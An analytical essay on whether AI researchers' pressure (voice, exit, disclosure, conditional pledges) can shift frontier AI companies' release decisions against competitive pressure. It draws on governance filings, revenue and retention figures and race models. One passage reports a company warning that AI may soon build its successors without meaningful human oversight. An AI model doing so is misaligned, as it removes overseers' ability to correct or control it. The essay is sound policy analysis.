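# Whether researchers can change AI companies' safety decisions against commercial pressure

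## What researcher pressure is and what it is set against

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are usually called frontier AI companies because they train the most capable general AI models. They employ staff who test new models for danger before customers get them. If those staff see the test results for a finished model and ask the company to delay it for three months, the model earns nothing during that time, the company still pays for its computers, and a rival may release first. Someone other than the staff who asked usually decides whether to delay the release.

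Researcher pressure is deliberate action by a company's current or former technical staff to change what the company decides. It ranges from writing a blunt memo to testifying before a legislature. Competitive pressure works against it, and is the loss a company expects if it slows down or spends more on safety and its rivals do not. Optimists about researcher pressure cite how few people can do this technical work, while sceptics point to the race between the companies.

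### Voice, exit and disclosure

The basic terms come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman about what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), a survey of political campaigning by AI researchers, applies the distinction to people who work on AI and quotes Hirschman's description of voice as the power to "change, rather than escape from" a situation one objects to.

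In an AI company, voice means objecting while keeping the job, by internal argument, petition or open letter. Exit means resigning over a decision, or threatening to. Besides Hirschman's voice and exit, AI staff have used disclosure, which means giving information about the company to regulators, outside experts or the press. People can do this while working at the company or years after leaving, and it works through third parties who may have powers that staff lack.

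How well someone can use each of these depends on their role. Safety staff are best placed for voice and disclosure because they hold the test results. The researchers who build the models have the strongest threat of exit because the work slows when they leave. Senior scientists can expect executives to hear them in private, and outsiders notice if they leave. Former staff have already used their exit and no longer have a voice inside the company. They can still disclose what they know, but less freely if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company.

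People often combine these forms of pressure. William Saunders used exit and then disclosure. He resigned from OpenAI and in 2024 told a US Senate committee that he left because he had lost faith "that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The newsletter Understanding AI recounts his case and several like it.

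The methods can also undermine each other. An objection carries more weight when the objector could plausibly leave, but once she leaves she can no longer object from inside, and the colleagues who remain are probably less worried than she was. A run of resignations over safety could therefore reduce opposition inside a company. Disclosure can also reduce researchers' influence there, since executives tend to stop confiding in people they think will talk to a reporter.

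### Who has the formal power

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and supervises the chief executive, and the executives decide what to build and when to sell it. Executives set release dates unless the board chooses to do so itself. Frontier AI companies differ from this mainly in who picks the board.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the company's votes, according to the investor service Webull. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so its scientists answer to the executives of a much larger business. OpenAI's structure includes a nonprofit foundation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that foundation matters less to investors than Anthropic's legal form, but it made the comparison in passing and did not analyze the foundation's powers.

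Anthropic had to describe its governance in detail when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that vote fills the other three seats.

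Outside investors have very little say in Anthropic's decisions. The company acknowledges in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in shares that carry no general vote. Several of Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing, although Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier using those rights as pressure.

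A request for a three-month delay would go to the executives. The board sits above them and has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust sits above most of the board, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, drawing on the same filing, adds that the trust's disclosed powers do not let it dismiss the chief executive directly. It could replace directors, and the new directors could then replace him. That might help with a company that has drifted for years, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over a launch three weeks away.

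Anthropic's structure does give its executives room to agree when researchers ask for a delay. The company warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value, and an investor who disliked a particular delay would have no realistic way to vote it down. Its executives therefore have a weaker excuse than those at most companies for saying that shareholders would never allow a delay. But the structure doesn't require them to delay, and the decision stays with the executives and the board.

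Understanding AI judged in September 2026 that nobody, including government, would force AI companies to change how they work within the next few months. The US House of Representatives was starting a seven-week recess, and US and Chinese officials were far from a deal.

Anthropic planned to give employees other than its founders a special class of stock, with votes on "certain limited matters" and no claim on profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI had described them as votes on specified protections. Neither description suggests that employees would have a say in when a model is released.

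Researchers mostly have influence without a vote, and part of that influence comes from knowledge. Executives cannot easily judge a dangerous-capability test themselves, so they depend on the people who ran it. Belfield treats AI researchers as what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts with recognised authority on a subject and some shared beliefs about what should happen. Such groups persuade best when the issue is uncertain and prominent, respected data exist, and the decision is still at an early or technical stage. It also helps if the experts can reach the people who decide and are more credible and more united than their opponents.

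In 2020, before language models earned anyone serious money, Belfield thought that AI researchers largely met these conditions, though he left open whether they would stay united. For a safety team that wants a delay, timing and unity look like the difficult conditions to meet. A worrying test result is more likely to delay a release if nobody has promised customers a date yet, and an executive who wants to go ahead can often find a well-qualified colleague who thinks the model is fine.

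### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus figures in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was about $17 billion, according to the company. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its figures come largely from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one for the quarter's revenue, and the operating loss in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) comes originally from another.

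OpenAI's annualized revenue is even less certain. One of Reuters' unnamed sources put it at $50 billion in October, with a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An unconfirmed report in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) said that it was no higher two months later and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's projections.

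| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $10bn (unnamed source) | about $17bn (company figure) |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% (unnamed source) | about 47% (company figures) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9bn (unnamed source) | $567m (company figure) |
| Sales at an annual rate | about $50bn, end of November (unconfirmed) | about $68bn (third quarter times four) |
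| Valuation | $1.25tn, sought in a funding round (press reports) | about $1.3tn, or $1.8tn fully diluted, which counts shares not yet issued (market price, 19 November) |

The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Business Today attributes a much larger Anthropic loss, about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, largely to the cost of computing. That is hard to reconcile with an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter, and the operating figure is probably the better guide to what the business costs to run.

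A delay over safety concerns puts financial pressure on Anthropic because the payments it has already committed to still fall due. Its contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, commit it to about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and roughly $900 billion in all, with payments running as late as 2045. The first year's payments average about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than everything the company was earning per month in the third quarter. According to Zinner, Anthropic also orders capacity well before it expects to use it.

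A three-month delay need not ruin Anthropic. The same computers can serve older models or train other ones, and the company kept about $117 billion from its stock market listing, more than enough for that first year of commitments. OpenAI looks more exposed. If the reported figures are right, it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, and it needs investors to keep covering the difference. Its executives will also be reluctant to delay the next model if, as Reuters' source says, the company told those investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra.

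Losing their competitive position is probably the larger fear for both companies. OpenAI had slipped behind Anthropic by some measures earlier in 2026, then regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts, while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%. Growth rates fall as companies get bigger, so OpenAI's recovery may not have caused the slowdown. Still, executives who have watched the ranking change within a year will be very reluctant to lose three months.

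Researchers also have a financial stake in their companies. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, at least on paper. That wealth makes it easier to resign, but it also gives those who still hold shares a personal reason to hope that the next model ships on time.

### Three kinds of demand

Staff have asked technology companies for very different things, and accounts of "employee activism" tend to run them together.

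Some demands are about who may use a product. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Other demands are about how the company treats its staff. Later that year 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. According to Belfield, this helped end forced arbitration for full-time workers, which had required them to settle disputes privately instead of in court. In a third kind of demand, which includes the request for a three-month delay, staff want the company to limit training or release by building a model more slowly, releasing it later, or not building it at all.

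Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others, chiefly because their costs differ. Refusing a customer loses the company that customer's money. Better treatment of staff may add some legal bills, but it can also help with hiring. A limit on training or release affects everything the company sells and helps its rivals for as long as it lasts. Support differs too, since thousands of people with no technical background can agree that harassment is wrong, whereas a dispute over whether a model is safe enough may divide the few who understand the tests.

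None of the employee campaigns in Belfield's survey, which covers 2013 to 2019, asked a company to hold back an AI model because it might be dangerous. The closest was the protest against Project Dragonfly, a search engine that Google was developing for China. Staff wanted the project stopped because they objected to censorship, not because they feared Google would be unable to control the search engine.

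### How to tell whether pressure worked

A concession is a change in a company's conduct that follows pressure, whether or not the pressure caused it. A claim that staff changed a company's decision holds up only if the company changed course, would not have done so anyway, gave up significant revenue, time or competitive position, and kept to the new course.

A boycott from outside the AI companies illustrates how hard it is to show that researcher pressure changed a decision. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon stated that it would do no such work. Belfield lists the boycott among examples of organising by the AI community, and it appears to have worked within weeks. But KAIST's reply was a clarification, so it is unclear whether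 the university had any plan to abandon. If it had none, it gave up little by making the statement, which in any case does not show what the centre did in later years. The boycott may well have achieved something, but the public record supports only a modest claim about its effect.

It is usually hardest to establish whether the company would have acted anyway, because companies seldom admit to giving in to pressure and often have several reasons for what they do. Business Today reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had delayed its stock market listing to address safety concerns. That may have been a reason, but OpenAI also had ordinary financial reasons to wait, since it was losing more than it earned and a rival with stronger sales was about to list first. Even if safety was the reason, that would not prove that staff forced the decision. Better evidence would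 be a company dropping a plan it had already announced, documents or testimony about the internal argument, or a rival in the same position that went ahead when its staff kept quiet.

The size of a concession matters because a small one may be only a way to end an argument. A company can publish principles or set up a committee without changing any launch date. Outsiders also rarely know a model's original launch date, so a company can announce a pause that it had already planned for commercial reasons. Even a real delay gains the staff very little if the company holds one model back for three months and then gives the safety team three months less to test its successor.

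## The two arguments: scarce staff and competing companies

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AI researchers who disagreed with what a company was doing should "vote with their feet". Researchers were scarce, he said, so each had a lot of power. Belfield opens his survey with that remark, and the case for researcher pressure still rests mostly on the same argument. The case against starts from the fact that if staff persuade one company to slow down, its rivals can continue at full speed.

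### Why losing researchers is expensive

Belfield takes his idea of bargaining power from labour economics. A group has it when a breakdown in talks would badly hurt the other side but be tolerable for the group. In 2020 AI researchers seemed to meet both conditions. Their employers could not easily replace them or keep operating with very few staff, while the researchers had savings and could find similarly well-paid work elsewhere.

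Belfield thought AI researchers' shared culture mattered as well as their scarcity. They had gone to the same few conferences for years and published on the same free websites. They had already acted together on smaller matters, such as boycotting a journal that charged for access. People with that much in common find it easier to agree on an objection and to trust each other when they raise it. Belfield also cites a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. The sample is too small to be reliable, but the result is consistent with the idea that an AI researcher's threat to resign was more believable than most.

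Belfield doubted that staff would keep this leverage. Universities were training more people, few technology workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. Nobody knew how scarce the talent was, since estimates of the pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. He also expected the community to become less cohesive as it grew and its members no longer all met at the same small conferences. Five years later, Reis (2025) repeated Belfield's account of staff leverage in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, but noted that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened.

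Researchers' pay suggests that they are still scarce. Belfield quotes a 2018 report that AI specialists with little industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. In 2025 OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million across its roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, though many of those employees probably do no research.

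Companies seem to set the highest offers by asking what they would lose if a rival got the person. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, explains this with the cost of a failed training run. A bad setting can force a company to restart a run, and a few days of wasted electricity and hardware can cost more than 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million), so a researcher who prevents one such failure is cheap at several million. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, although its spokesman denied that anyone had received one that large.

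When a researcher leaves, part of what the company loses is their knowledge. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes how Chinese companies hire each other's staff for their "recipes", or what they have learned about mixing data, choosing a training method and avoiding failed experiments. After Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, he quickly helped ByteDance catch up in models that handle images and video. A recruiter in the article guesses that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

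What companies will pay for a researcher is a poor guide to how much leverage she has when she objects on principle. Her employer loses her work if she leaves for a university, but if she leaves for a rival, the rival also gains her knowledge of its methods. Her threat to leave is therefore strongest when she might join another frontier company, which may be no more careful than her current employer.

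Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued more broadly in late 2026 that companies are scared their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. A company with that fear might give way before anyone threatens to resign, because its reputation affects every later hire. Wiblin was calling for more pressure of this kind, so his account is an advocate's.

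If he is right, a company with a better reputation for safety should find it easier to keep its staff. Two sets of figures are relevant to this prediction. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many employees stayed at a company for at least two years, and Zeki counted how many research and advanced engineering staff each company hired for every one who left.

| | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
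|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, comes first in both columns. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. SignalFire's researchers thought some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team that was ready to move. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than it later became.

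The best evidence for Wiblin's argument is that Anthropic kept its staff although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's salaries. Something other than salary made them stay, plausibly the company's reputation for caution or shares that were multiplying in value, and these figures cannot separate their effects. DeepMind's record is hard to explain simply, because it nearly matched Anthropic on two-year retention, but Fortune (2026) reported that its hires per departure had fallen from about twelve in 2023 to about two.

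Even if Wiblin is right about the fear, a company can respond to it by protecting its image. A critic quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that because Anthropic wants to keep its employees, it is under strong pressure to appear to follow their values. Staff who can see the test results are harder to satisfy with appearances than outsiders are, but most employees at a large company never see them.

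Meta's figures suggest that a company can survive heavy losses of staff. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. This seems to conflict with Zeki's figure of three hires per departure, perhaps because the counts cover different jobs and periods. If the higher count of departures is right, Meta lost hundreds of scientists and kept training models. But those departures were spread over a year, and Meta could afford to refill the posts as it went. The loss of a whole team in the week before a launch would be much harder to cope with.

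### What weakens the threat

Companies pay much of the money in shares that vest, so employees receive them in instalments and forfeit the rest if they leave. If a researcher at OpenAI gets the 2025 average of $1.5 million a year and has two years of awards still to vest, resigning would cost her $3 million. A rival can make up the loss with its own shares, but a university or campaign group can't. Pay in shares therefore makes leaving frontier companies altogether much more expensive than moving between them.

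Vested shares tie employees to a company less than unvested ones do, but only if the employees can sell them. 宁明亮Seerning points out that employees of an unlisted company can turn their shares into money only when an outside buyer appears, for instance when investors offer to buy them. If a larger company hires the founders and leading researchers without buying the business, everyone else's stock options may be worthless.

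Researchers who leave may make little difference if less worried people replace them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made this argument in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its rivals would react with "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

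Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly because the field would lose some talent, but he thought the remaining companies would take the investment and many of the available people. On balance, he thought the world would be worse off. He has reasons to like this conclusion, since it justifies his job and his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. He also gave no figures for how much talent the field would lose, though his argument depends mostly on the slowdown being slight.

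His argument is also about people who leave for good, but a threat to resign works best when nobody has to carry it out. A company may give in to keep a team it could eventually replace. Its decision then depends on how long replacing the team would take and how much the company would lose in the meantime.

How easily an AI company can replace staff depends on who they are. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Google and Meta were the most common sources of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which also hired from companies such as Stripe and Databricks. Most people at those companies have never worked at an AI lab, so the labs can draw on a large supply of good engineers. It is much less clear that this supply includes many people who can lead a large training run. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strong for the average engineer but weaker for those few leaders.

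Staff may also be worried and still see no point in making a threat. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race", according to Fortune (2026). Employees who believe that slowing down alone would only help a more careless rival have no reason to demand it. If many of Anthropic's staff think this way, Anthropic may face fewer threats than its rivals would expect, even though it has the most worried employees.

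Automated AI research could further weaken staff's leverage, because a company that can get the work done by AI systems has less to fear from a walkout. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

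AI that writes 80% of the code does not do 80% of the research, because someone still has to choose the experiments and notice when a result makes no sense. Hiring figures also don't yet show engineers becoming dispensable. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that the collapse in engineering jobs that many people expected from coding assistants had not happened, although technology hiring as a whole was stuck at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. The report covers technology companies in general, and a frontier AI company could automate its own work much sooner.

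For a while, automation might even strengthen the few people who direct the AI systems, at the expense of everyone else, since each of them would be responsible for more of the company's output. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the extraordinary pay goes to whichever job is currently the bottleneck and moves when the bottleneck does, even if the person who held that job is as good as ever. Leverage probably moves the same way. Researchers who expect AI systems to take over their work therefore have a reason to press their demands early, while a company that expects this has a reason to stall.

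### When a threat is large enough

To illustrate how these considerations fit together, suppose a company concedes when q × L is greater than C, where q is the chance that staff carry out their threat, L is what the company loses if they do, and C is what it costs to give them what they want.

Suppose that losing a team would cost a company $2 billion, and executives think there is a 20% chance that the team will carry out its threat to leave. The expected loss is $0.4 billion. That is enough to justify a concession that costs almost nothing, such as a new committee or a published policy, but not a delay that costs $5 billion. Even if the executives were certain that the team would leave, the delay would cost more than losing the team. At a 20% chance, the departures would have to cost more than $25 billion for the delay to be cheaper.

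The rule helps explain why a company can fear its staff and still refuse their most important demands. Unvested shares and the belief that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone lower q. Easy replacement and automation lower L. The company can also change q and L itself, for example by raising pay or dismissing the organisers. L should be a net figure, because a company that agrees to a delay may lose other employees who joined to work at the frontier.

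Argument can work where a threat would fail, because it can change the executives' estimate of C. If a safety team shows that a model is likely to cause an expensive accident, launching on time also has a cost, so a delay costs less than it seemed to. Executives might then accept the same three-month delay they would have refused under threat, but only if they believe the evidence, and they have a strong motive not to believe it.

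Most of C in this example comes from competition. If rivals also delayed their models, the company would lose fewer customers and could make many of its sales later, so C might fall from $5 billion to less than $0.4 billion. The same weak threat would then be enough. Staff who want a costly concession can therefore either raise q × L inside one company or lower C by acting across several. Unions that span companies are one way to lower C, though agreements between competitors to slow down can raise antitrust problems.

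Raising q × L partly depends on getting people to act together. Someone who signs a letter of demands alone is easy to punish and unlikely to succeed, but by the three-hundredth signature, signing carries little risk and the letter may work. Reis draws on the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, whose theory of critical mass holds that collective action needs some minimum number of people or amount of money to get going. Below that minimum, people can all be waiting for others to act first.

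At a hypothetical company with 200 researchers, ten would sign a letter whatever happened, and 40 more would join once they saw ten names on it. Another 100 would sign only after 60 people had, and the last 50 never would. The letter stops at 50 names. Executives conclude that three quarters of their researchers are content, although 150 would have signed if they had known how many others were willing to.

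A conditional pledge gets round this. Researchers sign in confidence, and the organisers publish the names only if at least 140 people sign. The 100 cautious researchers can now sign safely, because their names become public only when they would have been willing to sign anyway. The letter comes out with 150 names. If fewer than 140 people sign, nobody outside learns who did, as long as the organisers keep the names secret.

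Pledges to resign could work the same way and would raise q × L more. Each person's threat becomes more believable when she knows she will not be leaving alone, and a company that loses 150 researchers at once cannot replace them one by one. But executives know that someone who has promised to give up $3 million in shares may change her mind when the time comes. Signatures on a letter are much easier to collect, but executives learn much less from them.

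Companies could also make conditional promises, agreeing to delay a model if named rivals do the same. This would avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone, which is the main difficulty with a unilateral promise to pause, such as the one Anthropic made and later dropped. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported that the signatories said no single company could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

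Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off holding back together but each does better by going ahead. Karnofsky rejects that description because he thinks too many people in the industry do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If he is right, a rival offered a joint delay will decline, and only rules that bind every company would lower C. For this reason, he thinks achieving a low level of risk requires government policy. Since he spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said publicly that AI development may need pacing. That suggests at least one of Anthropic's rivals might accept a joint delay, though Altman gave up very little by saying so.

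### How rivals react

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of being overtaken mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

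A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). That level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its precautions if the others keep theirs.

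With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team settles at half safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because talent and resources then mostly decide who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

More competitors usually increase the risk in the model, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The main result agrees with a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which more of an industry's fixed pool of resources goes to speed when more companies share it.

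Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 4, their formulas give zero risk when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is about 8% when each team knows only its own capability and about 23% when both teams know everything. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, but has no particular reason to do so without that information.

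The same model can show what happens when staff make one company more careful. In this example, two teams, A and B, have capabilities drawn from 0 to 4, and both start at half safety, a level made up for illustration. Both teams would choose complete safety at µ = 4 if left to themselves without information.

| A's safety | B's safety | A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
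| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 28% | 72% |

When A's staff push it to complete safety, A wins less often because it must now beat B by more than half a point of capability. A disaster is still less likely, since every win for A is harmless and B is no more dangerous than before. If B responds by cutting its own precautions, the benefit shrinks, disappearing when B's safety falls to about 0.25. If B abandons its precautions entirely, A's staff have made a disaster much more likely than before.

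Losing the race is not enough to produce that result here. If A's caution drove so many customers and researchers to B that B always won, the chance of disaster would only return to 50%, provided that B kept its precautions at 0.5. Karnofsky's warning about recruiting therefore matters most when A was already the safer company. If µ is 1 and A's precautions start at 0.7 and B's at 0.2, pushing A to complete safety raises the chance of disaster from 74% to 78%, because B, the more careless company, then wins nearly every time.

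It is less obvious why B would cut its precautions in response to A improving its own. Under the model's payoffs, this would be foolish, because winning with no precautions means certain disaster, which is worth nothing to B. At µ = 4, B's best reply to a fully careful A is to be fully careful as well. A rival that did not believe in the danger at all would have had no precautions to cut. If B's precautions were always at 0, raising A's from 0.5 to 1 would lower the chance of disaster from 81% to 72%.

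So the worst case happens only if a rival was holding back solely because A was a close competitor, and now sees A's caution as a chance to take a permanent lead. Some executives may well think this way. The model can barely represent this behavior, because each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the other does later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for such responses. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As the gap widens, the risk grows or stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh call it racing when both companies always go at full speed. In their pacing strategy,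 companies that are level with each other develop AI up to the point safety research has reached, then advance only as fast as it does.

Racing brings faster growth, so pacing has to make up for that with lower risk. In the model, if two companies are level with each other and with safety research, both do at least as well by pacing when the risk from racing is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. For example, if profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing gives up 5 percentage points of growth. Pacing is then worth it to both companies if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%.

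One company might still gain by breaking away while the other paces, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out when neither would want to. Both companies race when the risk is low, but racing cannot last when the risk is high, because each would rather hold back than be destroyed. At risk levels in between, both can race or both can pace, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

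Researcher pressure could do the most in that middle range. A company there would pace without being forced to sacrifice $5 billion if it trusted its rival to pace too, and staff could help build that trust by making the same demand at both companies. Because researchers run the tests, they can also change how large executives believe the risk is. Neither approach would help much if the rival's executives think the danger is negligible, as Karnofsky believes many people in the industry do.

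Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about what happens when companies know each other's progress. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models until release, because a company that breaks away can build a longer lead before its rival finds out. The results differ mostly because Armstrong and colleagues model a single contest, where knowing that a rival is close tempts the leader to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh model a long contest, where the same knowledge lets companies catch each other cheating. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide to what happens when a researcher discloses how far ahead her company's internal models are. Her disclosure could still start a race if the rivals have not yet agreed to hold back.

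## What employee protests at technology companies have won since 1970

Nobody seems to have counted how often technology companies give in when their staff protest. What researchers have counted is the protests.

"Unlikely Organizers", an article by JS Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo in the labour-relations journal ILR Review, examines why American technology workers have begun organising when most observers expected them not to. It also looks at what the change reveals about power in the industry, according to *JS Tan ILR Review Article*, a notice from Tan's department, MIT DUSP. Why workers protest is a separate question from what their protests achieved. The fullest source on the protests themselves is Collective Action in Tech, a public archive that Tan helped to build.

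*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) reports more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of those 25 opposed particular contracts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched a news database, in English only, for articles about the computing industry in which a word such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of one such as "employee" or "contract". They counted an event if at least two current or recent technology workers acted together over a cause that mattered to people outside the company, so a researcher who resigned alone was not included. Seven large American companies accounted for 58% of the actions.

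American technology workers took one workplace action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021, according to Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*. The public copy of Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's archive, *Collective Action in Tech* (2020), held 506 entries when they last updated it in March 2023. Many of the later entries are about pay and union votes at warehouses, shops and delivery firms. Each entry has a date, a description and a link, but no separate field for the employer's response.

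*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) sorts 150 of the archive's ethics-related actions by method. Letters and petitions made up 73 of them and protest strikes only 11, so staff tended to choose methods that required little sacrifice and gave executives little reason to expect resignations. The paper describes several successful campaigns and acknowledges that other actions failed, but it doesn't calculate a success rate.

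Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for protests at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025, including those by individuals, and found 153. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Abdalla believes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and partly because they now sign contracts they can't cancel in response to worker pressure. That is plausible, but he did not count successes, and he wants activists to adopt more radical tactics, so he has a reason to think the moderate ones are failing. Newspapers also reported fewer protests at both companies after the late 2010s, but Abdalla can't tell how much of the fall came from fewer protests and how much from changes in what newspapers chose to cover.

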